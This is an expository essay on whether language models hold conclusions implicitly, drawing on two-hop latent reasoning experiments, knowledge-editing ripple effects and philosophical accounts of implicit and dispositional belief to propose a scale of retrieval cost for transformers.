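Representationalists can also give up the idea of a single store. Ludwig's slides summarize a 2018 reply to Schwitzgebel by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who argue that people keep beliefs in separate fragments that become available in different contexts. If this view is applied to models, a fact that a model can produce from the article but not in response to a question could be fully stored in one fragment, while the question gives access only to others.

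## Implications the model has not yet computed

A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have learned this as a single fact. Or it may have learned only that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and combined them when it processed the prompt. In the second case, the weights contain no direct link between Dallas and Austin.

Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts. The item that connects the facts, here Texas, is the bridge. For any conclusion that follows from facts in a model's weights, there are four possibilities:

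- The weights contain the conclusion itself, and the model recalls it like any other fact.
- The model derives the conclusion within a single forward pass.
- The model derives it only if it can write down intermediate steps.
- The model can't derive it in practice, even with written steps.

The last can happen when the model has encoded one of the facts but can't recall it, or when the reversal curse keeps it from using a fact in the direction the conclusion requires.

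A conclusion that the model has not stored but can derive may count as implicit content if it follows readily from what the model has stored. Experiments can help establish how readily it follows.

### Why a model can't store every conclusion

Suppose that a model knows about a million entities, and that each has ten relations to other entities, such as a person's birthplace, employer or spouse. That makes 10 million facts. Each fact leads to an entity with ten relations of its own, so there are 100 million chains of two facts and a billion chains of three. In general,

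number of chains of *k* facts = 1,000,000 × 10ᵏ

Each chain of facts yields a conclusion, such as who is married to the founder of the company someone works for. Storing that conclusion separately takes about 20 bits, which can distinguish slightly more than a million possible answers. The conclusions of the trillion six-fact chains would therefore take up 20 trillion bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has only 16 trillion bits, so they would not fit even if the model stored nothing else.

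A compressed list could be much shorter, since all the conclusions follow from the same 10 million facts. But the obvious way to compress it is to keep only the facts and have the model derive the conclusions when someone asks for them.

This arithmetic doesn't rule out storing the conclusions of short chains. Storing all 100 million two-fact conclusions would take 2 billion bits, and a model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits. Such a model could store many of these conclusions separately, especially those that its training text often states. Finding out whether it stores the link between Dallas and Austin this way requires an experiment.

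### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they also traced how the model does addition. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, which often have a recognizable meaning. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.

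On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas features and the capital-naming features promoted "Austin".

This account describes the substitute model, which only approximates the original. The researchers therefore tested the account by suppressing groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

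In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the bridge. They identified features for California from a similar prompt about the state containing Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only had a stored link between Dallas and Austin, it should not have given this answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The second step evidently retrieves the capital of whichever state is active. Other replacements also worked, although some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

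This is good evidence that the model derives the conclusion in one pass. But the researchers also found a direct connection from the Dallas features to the features for saying "Austin", which bypasses Texas. The model therefore seems to store some association between the two cities as well, which would not be surprising, since many texts about Texas mention both. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut in this case.

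The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples in which it worked. The Dallas case shows that a commercial model can combine two stored facts without writing out the intermediate step, but not how often models do so.

### When the second step comes too late

Sohee Yang and colleagues had looked for the same two steps on a larger scale in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), where "latently" means without writing down intermediate steps. They gave 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", to Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

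They tested the two steps separately. For the first, they checked whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" made the activations represent Stevie Wonder more strongly than a description of someone else did. For the second, they checked whether strengthening that representation moved the model's answer closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. For some types of question, they found signs of both steps in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not the second.

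In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran and colleagues proposed an explanation for why a model can fail to combine two facts it has stored. They studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" and found that the model identified John Lennon in its early layers, then worked out the answer in later ones. Suppose the weights linking Lennon to Yoko Ono are in layer 10, but the model does not identify Lennon until layer 15. The model has stored both facts, but by the time it identifies Lennon, it has already passed the layer that could supply his spouse.

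"Hopping Too Late" tested whether models get some questions wrong because they compute an intermediate answer in too late a layer to use it. The experiment inserted a vector from a later layer at an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For up to 66 per cent of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such transfer produced the right answer. Because any one working transfer counted as a success, lateness may have caused fewer of the errors than this figure suggests.

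Writing out the steps solves the problem in a similar way. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. An unmodified model would then need written steps to derive the conclusions that Biran and colleagues recovered, even though its weights contain all the necessary facts.

This explanation assumes that layers carry out the steps in the order the question requires. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions that assumption and considers whether models might reach some answers in other ways.

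### Facts learned separately

Real facts are a problem for such tests because a model's training text may have stated the conclusion. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new text.

The models could recall each invented fact perfectly, but they could answer questions that required two of them only by writing out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. They sometimes succeeded without steps when one fact was invented and the other was something they already knew. For example, a model that has learned that a fictional woman comes from a real city may be able to say which country she comes from. The models could therefore combine facts in one pass, but apparently not if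 they had learned both by fine-tuning on separate texts.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether the problem would disappear if a model learned the facts in its initial training. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered about 97 per cent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 per cent of questions that required combining two facts, such as when somebody's friend was born. Models with 774 million parameters did no better on the combined questions than models with 124 million.

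The researchers then added texts that connected two facts, but only for some of the people. With the best mixture of texts, a model correctly answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions about people in this group who had not appeared in its later training on questions. For people who had appeared only in ordinary biographies, it still answered about 1 per cent correctly. No mixture raised the score on three-hop questions above 2 per cent.

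The model could have reached 76 per cent by recalling answers rather than deriving them. The added texts were about the same people as the test questions, so they may have stated many of the conclusions outright. On their own, texts that left out the bridge, like "Zinedine's closest friend was born in May", raised the score to between 54 and 71 per cent, while texts that also named the friend had almost no effect.

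This makes sense if the model was learning to store conclusions. When a text names the friend, the model can predict the birthday from what it has already learned about him, without linking the birthday to Zinedine. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

A smaller experiment shows how a model can have a fact and still be unable to use it in the second step of a two-hop question. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on facts about abstract symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in those examples, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own,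 the model remained close to chance however long training continued.

When the model answered a question about a single fact, its lower layers retrieved the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieved the bridge, the intermediate entity that links the two facts, and the upper layers then had to retrieve the answer from it. The upper layers had learned to do this only for facts in the two-hop examples.

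Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so the model ran the same weights twice, which is called a looped architecture. The second run could use facts that were previously available only to the lower layers, and the model succeeded on all types of test question. Looping may not always be enough, since *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that ordinary looped models still fail to combine separately learned facts.

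In the original model, then, both facts were in the weights, but the model could not derive the conclusion in one pass.

### What newer models can do without reasoning tokens

These failures concern small models or facts added by fine-tuning. Larger models do better with facts learned during initial training, but their success depends on the kind of question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) tested them on questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" just because her name and that country often occur together, so the study excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in training text.

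Without written steps, the best models answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but only 5 per cent when it was a year. The first figure is strong evidence that the models derived the answers in one pass, because the way the questions were selected makes it unlikely that the models had already stored the answers. The second suggests that models can store two facts and almost never combine them without writing out the steps.

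Tests that don't exclude shortcuts are harder to interpret. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of well-known facts. Each model knew at least 19 of the 20 first facts and all 20 second facts, but it answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions, depending on the model and the wording. A common mistake was to stop at the intermediate answer, for example by giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. One chain led from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. A model could get that one right without combining the two facts, because it has probably stored that the tower is in Paris.

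Models also have difficulty combining facts that are in their input rather than stored in their weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, told them that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Even with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably did better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Retrieval from the weights can't have been the obstacle, because everything the models needed was in seven short sentences of input.

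The newest commercial models seem to be much better at this. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani published an informal test on the forum LessWrong that compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He ran 24 prompts at least 20 times on each model and told the models to answer immediately. According to OpenAI's interface, they used no reasoning tokens.

Several of his questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the person a capital city had named its airport after. The table shows how often the models answered correctly as the questions identified that city more and more indirectly.

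| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By its name, Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can manage two or three. He made up many of the questions himself, so the models are unlikely to have stored the answers. He acknowledges that Astra may sometimes get the right answer without going through every step. The samples are small and nobody has traced these answers through the model's activations, but the results would be hard to explain without some derivation inside the model.

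Astra may process prompts differently from earlier models. According to Fortune (2026), the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses a looped architecture, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use. Subramani suggests that looping could give the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, as Biran and colleagues' explanation would predict. He notes that OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence.

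If Subramani is right, whether a model can derive a conclusion "in one pass" depends partly on how its designers define a pass. Two models could store the same facts in their weights, but one could derive a conclusion internally that the other has to write out.

Researchers can also overestimate how often a model needs written steps to combine facts. A model that answers a two-hop question only when it can use reasoning tokens may have needed them to retrieve one of the facts, since Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning tokens also help with single-fact questions. To show that the model needed written steps to combine the facts, researchers first have to confirm that it can recall each fact without reasoning.

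### Ripple effects after an edit

Another way to test whether conclusions follow from stored facts is to change one of the facts. If an edit changes a woman's stored citizenship to Japanese, the model's answer about her country's head of state should also change. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues proposed an early version of this test in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). In one example, a model that has come to accept that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain. Its answer to the separate question of whether vipers are venomous should stay the same. The models they studied had only about 100 million parameters and were inconsistent even before any edits, giving the same answer to differently worded versions of a question less than 70 per cent of the time.

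The researchers also mapped which answers changed when they edited others, and found many connections that made no sense. A change in a related answer is therefore not enough to show that the model inferred the new answer from the edited fact; unrelated answers must also stay the same.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues used about 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, an edit that makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp should also make him the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The editing methods available at the time did not consistently produce such consequences. The best scores came from leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the prompt. The models could therefore derive some consequences from a fact in the prompt that they did not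 derive from the same fact edited into their weights.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured the gap between recalling facts and combining them in three newer models with seven or eight billion parameters. After fine-tuning on a new fact, the models could state it 97 to 100 per cent of the time. They also recalled 86 to 91 per cent of the second facts needed for two-hop questions, such as who a country's head of state is. If these rates are independent and the models combined the facts without loss, they should have answered at least 83 per cent (0.97 × 0.86) of the two-hop questions correctly. They answered about 30 per cent correctly, compared with about half when the questions relied on the original, unedited facts.

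According to Shi, fine-tuning teaches a model to output "Japan" without making Japan active where the second step needs it. In a question about the head of state of "the country she is a citizen of", the second step needs it at the end of the quoted phrase. Shi compared the activations there with those produced by a country's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, 24 layers into the network, the activations were closer to the new answer than to the old one for only 38 per cent of the questions, up from 23 per cent before the edit.

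When the questions were phrased as sentences to complete, replacing the activations at this position with those for the new country raised the model's accuracy from 21–28 per cent to 54–55 per cent, depending on the editing method. The second step was therefore working in many of the cases the model had got wrong. Shi also developed a training method that makes the phrase produce the right activations. With it, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 71 per cent of the two-hop questions about edited facts, compared with 54 per cent for the same chains before the edit.

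These results make it harder to infer anything from a failed ripple effect. An edited model that still names the old head of state may have stored him as a separate fact about the woman, or it may be deriving him again from her old country, which is still active at the phrase. Shi's intervention suggests that the model derived him again in many of the cases. The roughly 30 per cent of questions that the models got right after ordinary fine-tuning are better evidence, because the models derived those answers in one pass from a fact they had only just learned.

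### Inferences that training makes

In the experiments described so far, a model learned some facts and then had to combine them when it read a question. Training can also produce a conclusion that no training text contains. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on texts that gave the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. For example, separate texts might place it about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid.

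Together, the distances in the training texts identify the city as Paris, but no single text does. After training, the models could name the city and answer further questions about it without reasoning tokens or any of the distances in the prompt. In other experiments, a model shown only the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and a model shown only examples of a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition. The models were unreliable, especially smaller models and those trained on complicated patterns.

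This seems to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' finding that models can't combine two separately learned facts. A likely explanation is that the two kinds of conclusion are not equally useful during training. If the weights come to treat the code as another name for Paris, the model can better predict the distances in all the texts, so training favours that link. But if one text names someone's friend and another gives the friend's birthday, linking the first person to the birthday doesn't help the model predict either text, so training doesn't create that link.

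If this is right, the models in *Connecting the Dots* had already stored the conclusion before they were asked, even though their training texts never stated it. The alternative, that they recalled several distances and worked out the location within a single pass, seems much less plausible for models that often struggled to combine even two facts. In that case, we can't assume that a model still has to derive whatever its training texts leave unstated.

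## How much work retrieval may take before content no longer counts as held

A model activates Michael Jordan's sport within a few layers of reading his name. To name the tenth king of Nepal, it may first have to list the other nine. To say when someone's friend was born, it may first have to write down who the friend is. The weights contribute to all three answers, but the amount of work retrieval takes varies greatly.

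Philosophers and logicians have proposed several intermediate limits on how much work retrieval may take, mostly to explain how people can believe things they have never considered. With no limit, a mathematician who accepts the usual axioms would already hold theorems that nobody has proved. If content had to be active already, people would hold only what they are thinking about at the moment.

### Explicit and implicit belief

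Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to present a difficulty for representationalists, who can't plausibly claim that people store a separate representation for each of these beliefs. Representationalists usually respond by distinguishing explicit from implicit belief. A person believes something explicitly if they have a representation with that content that plays the right role in their thinking, and implicitly if they believe it without such a representation.

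Another example is the belief that 104 + 3 = 107. Harman points out in *Is There Mental Representation?* that almost everyone believes this, but few people have a representation of the sum in their minds, even unconsciously. He suggests that they believe it implicitly because their explicit beliefs obviously imply it and they can reach it from them without any real thought.

It is easy to confuse this pair of terms with occurrent and dispositional. Harman notes that a person may have many explicit beliefs that never become conscious, so a belief can be explicit without being occurrent. The two distinctions give four combinations:

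| | Occurrent | Dispositional |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | You are thinking that there are eight planets | You have stored this but are thinking about dinner |
| **Implicit** | Probably nothing | You have never considered whether there are fewer than 5,000 planets, but would agree at once |

The bottom left cell is probably empty because thinking that there are fewer than 5,000 planets requires a representation with that content. Once you think it, the belief is explicit, at least for the moment.

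In a language model, basketball is explicit and occurrent once the name "Michael Jordan" has brought it into the activations. The name of Jordan's mother is dispositional until a question retrieves it. It is also explicit if the weights contain a representation of that fact. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France may be only implicit. If the model derives this conclusion, it becomes explicit while the model processes that prompt. A person who has worked something out may remember it, but a deployed model's weights don't change, so it has to derive the conclusion again for the next user.

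Psychologists use "implicit" differently, to describe a memory that affects what someone does without their consciously recollecting it. Such a memory could still involve a stored representation, which would make it explicit in the philosophers' sense.

Some philosophers think people store map-like representations, which would make implicit beliefs unnecessary in the planets example. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets already shows that there are fewer than nine. Moving a mountain on a map immediately changes its distance from everything else on the map. But changing a sentence about how far the mountain is from the river leaves the sentences about other distances the same until someone works out the consequences.

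By this standard, the facts in a language model's weights behave more like sentences than like a map, at least after ordinary fine-tuning. When Shi's models learned a woman's new citizenship, they usually still named the wrong head of state for her country.

### Logical consequence

The most generous limit is to count everything that follows logically from what someone explicitly believes. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, used "implicit belief" in this sense. If K is the set of a believer's explicit beliefs, then

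q is an implicit belief if and only if K logically implies q

He was responding to a difficulty in the standard logic of belief, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka. In that logic, people believe whatever is true in every possible world compatible with their beliefs. If they believe p, and p logically implies q, then q is true in all those worlds, so they believe q. The logic therefore describes believers who have already drawn every logical conclusion from their beliefs, a problem called logical omniscience.

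Levesque kept this logic for implicit belief and proposed a weaker one for explicit belief. In the weaker logic, someone can explicitly believe both p and "if p then q" without explicitly believing q. He wanted a better and more computationally practical basis for AI systems that reason from a database of stated facts.

If people implicitly believe every logical consequence of what they accept, they have far too many beliefs. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1990, nobody had yet proved it, but mathematicians accepted the axioms from which it follows. By this criterion they all implicitly believed the theorem, including any who suspected that it was false.

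The problem is worse if the stored claims are inconsistent, because in standard logic every proposition follows from a contradiction. A model trained on texts that disagree with one another has probably stored some contradictory claims. If it implicitly held everything that followed from them, it would hold every proposition, including that there are eight planets and that there are nine.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a different definition of explicit belief: people explicitly believe a statement if they implicitly believe it and are aware of it. If being aware of a statement only means having considered it, this definition still counts Fermat's last theorem as explicitly believed during the three centuries when mathematicians were considering it but had no proof. Awareness would have to mean something like being able to work out that the statement is true, and the definition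 would then need a limit on how much work that may take.

Logical consequence is more useful for describing what someone ought to believe than what they actually believe. The Stanford entry mentions the view that anyone who believes p and that p implies q should believe q. This view allows for people who don't believe everything they should.

### Swift derivability

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a stricter requirement, that people implicitly believe what they can swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs. By this standard, people implicitly believe that there are fewer than nine planets and that 104 plus 3 is 107, but in 1990 they did not implicitly believe Fermat's last theorem, which had not yet been proved.

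However, swiftness comes in degrees, a problem that the Stanford entry traces to work by Hartry Field and William Lycan. Most people can answer 104 + 3 at once and need a moment for 104 + 37. They might need a minute for 104 × 37, and they would probably need to write out 104 × 3,748. No point in this series obviously separates the answers they already believe from those they could merely find out. The line between explicit and implicit beliefs can still be sharp, since it depends only on whether a representation exists.

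The derivation also has to start from explicit beliefs. If it could start from implicit ones, a long proof made of easy steps would count as swift because each line follows quickly from earlier lines, and mathematicians in 1990 might then count as having believed Fermat's last theorem.

Another ambiguity is whether a person has to find the answer or only check it. Most people can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but they need much longer to find two factors of 8,051 on their own. Similarly, a language model can sometimes pick the right band from a list when it can't name the band unaided. If checking is enough, the swiftly derivable facts include many that a model could not use during a task, because nobody would be there to suggest the answer.

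### Dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe

In his 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*, Robert Audi distinguishes beliefs a person already has from those they would only form, and the distinction does not depend on speed. A person has a dispositional belief if the content is already in memory and only needs to be retrieved. They have a mere disposition to believe if they have not formed the belief but would in suitable circumstances.

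A person who is asked for the capital of France usually retrieves a belief, whereas a person who hears "104 + 3" for the first time forms a new one, however quickly. On Audi's view, the second person was disposed to believe that the sum was 107 before hearing the question, but did not yet believe it. This view avoids attributing infinitely many beliefs about the number of planets to each person. It also implies that most people do not believe there are fewer than 5,000 planets until the question comes up, which sounds odd.

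Audi's distinction and swift derivability can give opposite results. If you need ten minutes to recall that your old friend's name is Konstantin, you had a dispositional belief about his name all along. You can work out that 104 + 3 = 107 in less than a second, but that belief is new. The amount of work it takes to produce some content is therefore a poor guide to whether a person has stored it.

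Harman raises a doubt about Audi's line. People who have never represented the sum still answer 107 immediately, so an immediate answer doesn't prove that a representation was stored. Perhaps all beliefs are likewise only abilities to respond appropriately to questions and other situations. Harman thinks this is probably wrong because, according to common sense, beliefs help cause what people do, and because the best available account of implicit belief explains it in terms of explicit belief. But he admits that this evidence is weak.

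Researchers have better evidence about language models because they can intervene on a model's intermediate steps, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. But the model in that case seemed both to derive Austin and to retrieve it directly, and Audi's distinction is easiest to apply when a system does only one of these.

### Kirsh's measure

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, treated explicitness as a matter of degree. He proposed that the less computation a given system needs to extract information from a representation, the more explicitly the representation encodes it.

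One of his examples is the expression "fifth root of 3125", which refers to the number 5, because 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125. Most readers have to calculate the root to know which number it is, so the expression encodes 5 less explicitly than the numeral "5" does. "The 17th root of 762,939,453,125" also refers to 5 but encodes it even less explicitly.

These results depend on the reader. Someone who has memorized the powers of 5 up to 5¹⁷ can recall the answer, so even the 17th root is fairly explicit for them. Similarly, a system that processes many things at once, as human vision does, may extract information from a picture much faster than it could extract the same information from a description.

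Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, explains how Kirsh arrived at this view. Words on a page seem explicit because each has a definite location and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when moved, and is immediately available to anyone who knows the language. Most of these properties do not carry over easily to a brain or neural network that spreads its representations over many units. Kirsh therefore replaced them with conditions on processing. One of these is that the system can read a symbol in constant time, meaning that the time does not grow with the size of the problem.

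The philosopher Andy Clark has defended a related view that considers both how easily a system can use information and in how many ways. The number of ways matters for language models because of the reversal curse, in which a model may retrieve a fact easily in one direction but fail in the other. A single measure of retrieval work for the whole fact would hide this difference.

Steiner objects that such views confuse how a system can use information with how it stores or carries it. Some active information, such as much of what the human visual system computes, is available only to a specialized part of the system. If explicitness requires wide availability, this information is not explicit, even though the brain is actively representing it. Something similar happens when language models identify John Lennon too late in their processing to retrieve his spouse.

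He also objects that these views blur the difference between occurrent and dispositional states, since a system can have easy access to information without accessing it now. On his own definition, which is closer to the ordinary idea of a representation, content is explicit at a given time if a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry it is active. That structure can share many of its parts with structures that carry other content, as long as it isn't identical to any of them.

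Both objections are much weaker if Kirsh's measure is used only to describe how far inactive content is from becoming active, and not to decide whether the system represents it. A fact can then be explicit but hard to reach, like Konstantin's name, or implicit but easy to reach, like the sum of 104 and 3.

### Three test cases

The criteria differ most clearly on unusual cases. The table applies them to a mathematician in 1990, a pocket calculator that nobody has yet used for this sum, and a person who has memorized the answer.

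| Criterion | Fermat's last theorem, for a mathematician who accepts the axioms | 104 + 3 = 107, for a calculator before anyone enters the sum | 104 + 3 = 107, for someone who has memorized it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Held implicitly | Not held, unless the circuits count as stating the rules of arithmetic | Held |
| Swift derivability | Not held | Not held, for the same reason | Held explicitly, so no derivation is necessary |
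| Audi's distinction | Not a dispositional belief | At most a disposition to produce the answer | Held as a dispositional belief |
| Kirsh's measure | Enormous amount of work | Nothing to measure yet | Very little work |

Only logical consequence gives a clearly wrong result for the theorem. The person who has memorized the sum is also an easy case, but only Audi's distinction separates this person from one who calculates quickly. Logical consequence doesn't distinguish the two, and Kirsh's measure does so only to the extent that recalling the sum takes less work than calculating it.

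The calculator is the hardest case, because it would display 107 faster than any person could say it. This speed is not enough for swift derivability, because the derivation has to start from something explicit, and an ordinary calculator contains no statements about arithmetic, only rules built into its circuits. The amount of work retrieval takes cannot settle whether a mechanism can hold content tacitly in this way.

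Kirsh's measure has a similar limitation. It assesses how explicitly a representation encodes some information, so it applies only when there is a representation to assess. After someone enters "104 + 3", the calculator has a representation from which it can extract 107 with very little work. Before then, it has no such representation, so the measure doesn't apply.

The same would be true of a transformer before it receives a prompt if its weights turned out to be more like circuits than stored statements. The measure can still be useful if we count the work from when the prompt arrives until the content is active. This leaves open whether the weights represent the content beforehand.

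### Believing that p or q

Chalmers arrives at infinitely many dispositional beliefs of the form *p or q* because any claim, true or false, can take the place of *q*. For example, if Jordan plays basketball, it follows that Jordan plays basketball or there are canals on Mars. Chalmers's definition requires only that a belief can be activated, which makes these beliefs hard to avoid.

The definition leaves out how much work it takes to make a belief active. Chalmers could reply by requiring that it take little work, so that retrieving Jordan's sport would qualify and proving a theorem would not.

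But a limit on labour excludes only the disjunctions that are too long or complicated to process. Once someone mentions canals on Mars, "Jordan plays basketball or there are canals on Mars" follows from "Jordan plays basketball" in one easy step. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Even if only a tiny fraction of them state a sensible proposition, there would be far too many to write down, though the number is finite. Levesque's weaker logic does not exclude the disjunctions either, since anyone who explicitly believes *p* in that logic also explicitly believes *p or q*.

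Perhaps the labour should include thinking of q. A believer who has only the first half of the disjunction would be very unlikely to think of the half about Mars unprompted, so the work would be enormous for almost every q. But the same is true of most beliefs about the number of planets. Hardly anyone would spontaneously think that there are fewer than 4,817 planets, yet this is supposed to be a typical implicit belief.

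The two examples should therefore be treated alike. In both, part of the content comes from the question, and the believer supplies the rest with little effort. Those who accept infinitely many implicit beliefs about planets have no reason to reject infinitely many beliefs in disjunctions. On Audi's view, people have only a disposition to form either sort of belief until they consider the matter.

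For Chalmers's thought-logging project, the infinity is a record-keeping problem. A log could list what the system represents explicitly and include an estimate of how much work the system can do to derive other things. A reader could then calculate whether that is enough work to derive a particular disjunction.

### A scale of retrieval cost for transformers

For a transformer, Kirsh's measure suggests a scale based on when a piece of content can first become active, given an ordinary prompt without hints. The table gives an example for each step and shows what would count as held if the limit were set at that step.

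| When the content can become active | Example | What the model would hold if this were the limit |
|---|---|---|
| On reading the name | Michael Jordan's sport | Mostly what people, places and things are best known for |
| Within one pass, given a question | The capital of the state containing Dallas | Also other facts it can recall on demand, and conclusions it can derive without writing |
| After reasoning tokens | The tenth king of Nepal | Also facts it can recall only with the help of related facts, and whatever it can work out in writing |
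| Only after further training | A fact that a model never gave in 128 attempts but recalled after practising on other questions | Potentially anything, since training can also add new facts |

For most purposes, it is too strict to count content as held only if it becomes active when the model reads the name. If a model can immediately name Michael Jordan's mother when asked, it would be strange to deny that it held her name just because reading "Michael Jordan" did not activate it. The same standard would rule out many ordinary human beliefs. Harry may think plaid ties are hideous without thinking so every time he hears the word "plaid".

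Some content is available within one forward pass. In a standard transformer, each token passes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard, so a pass roughly satisfies Kirsh's condition of constant time, although attention takes more computation when the prompt is long. Retrieval within one pass is also the closest to what Harman meant by reaching a conclusion without any real thought.

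A limit of one pass would count Austin as held whether the model retrieved it directly from Dallas or derived it through Texas. It would not capture Audi's distinction, since both routes fit into one pass. It would also make what a model holds depend on its architecture, since looping can let a model derive more in one pass from the same facts. People who learn the same facts also differ in what they can infer immediately, so this dependence is less strange than it may seem.

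**Available after reasoning tokens.** Each token a model writes adds another pass. In a model with 48 layers, a single pass allows 48 layers of computation for the last token. If the model first writes 2,000 reasoning tokens, it can use another 96,000, and each later token can draw on what it wrote earlier. This step therefore covers a much wider range of computation than the ones before it, from reciting a short list of kings to producing a proof after hours of writing.

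If reasoning tokens were unlimited, any theorem a model could eventually prove would count as held before the model wrote the first line of the proof. This criterion would share much of the problem with logical consequence, although it would still exclude theorems the model could never prove. Anyone who counts content reached through reasoning as held therefore has to limit the number of tokens, and no particular limit is an obvious choice.

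The budget should also depend on how many tokens the model needs, which may be far fewer than it writes. A model that writes 2,000 tokens before naming a king may have been able to answer after 50. Researchers could estimate the difference by stopping the reasoning at various points and asking for the answer.

**Content available only after further training** does not really belong on Kirsh's scale, because the scale applies to a given system and training changes the weights.

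The Stanford entry describes a case from human memory in which people memorize pairs of words, such as "bird" and "truck", and two weeks later can no longer recall most of them. If they then learn the forgotten pairs more easily than they did the first time, psychologists count this as implicit memory. The people evidently kept something from the first time, but before relearning the pairs they could not answer "truck" when given "bird". The model in the last row of the table may be in a similar position.

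### Unreliable answers

The boundaries between these steps are less clear when a model answers correctly only some of the time. If it gives the right answer in a single pass with a probability of 0.05, the fact is sometimes available within one pass, but getting one right answer takes 1 / 0.05 = 20 passes on average. The model would also have to recognize which of the 20 answers was right. If it can't, it may have produced the answer without being able to use it.

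A full measure of the work retrieval takes would therefore need to include the model's reliability. For example, one could measure how much work the model needs to answer correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. A fact that it recalls in half of its immediate answers, but in 95 per cent of its answers after 100 reasoning tokens, would then belong to the third step. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the same fact would belong to the second step.

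### Whether a single limit is enough

The scale of retrieval work has two boundaries that are not arbitrary. The first is the end of a forward pass, because a standard transformer can do only a fixed number of steps before it has to produce a token. The second is a change in the weights, because after that the answer comes from a different system. Between them, the amount of work increases gradually.

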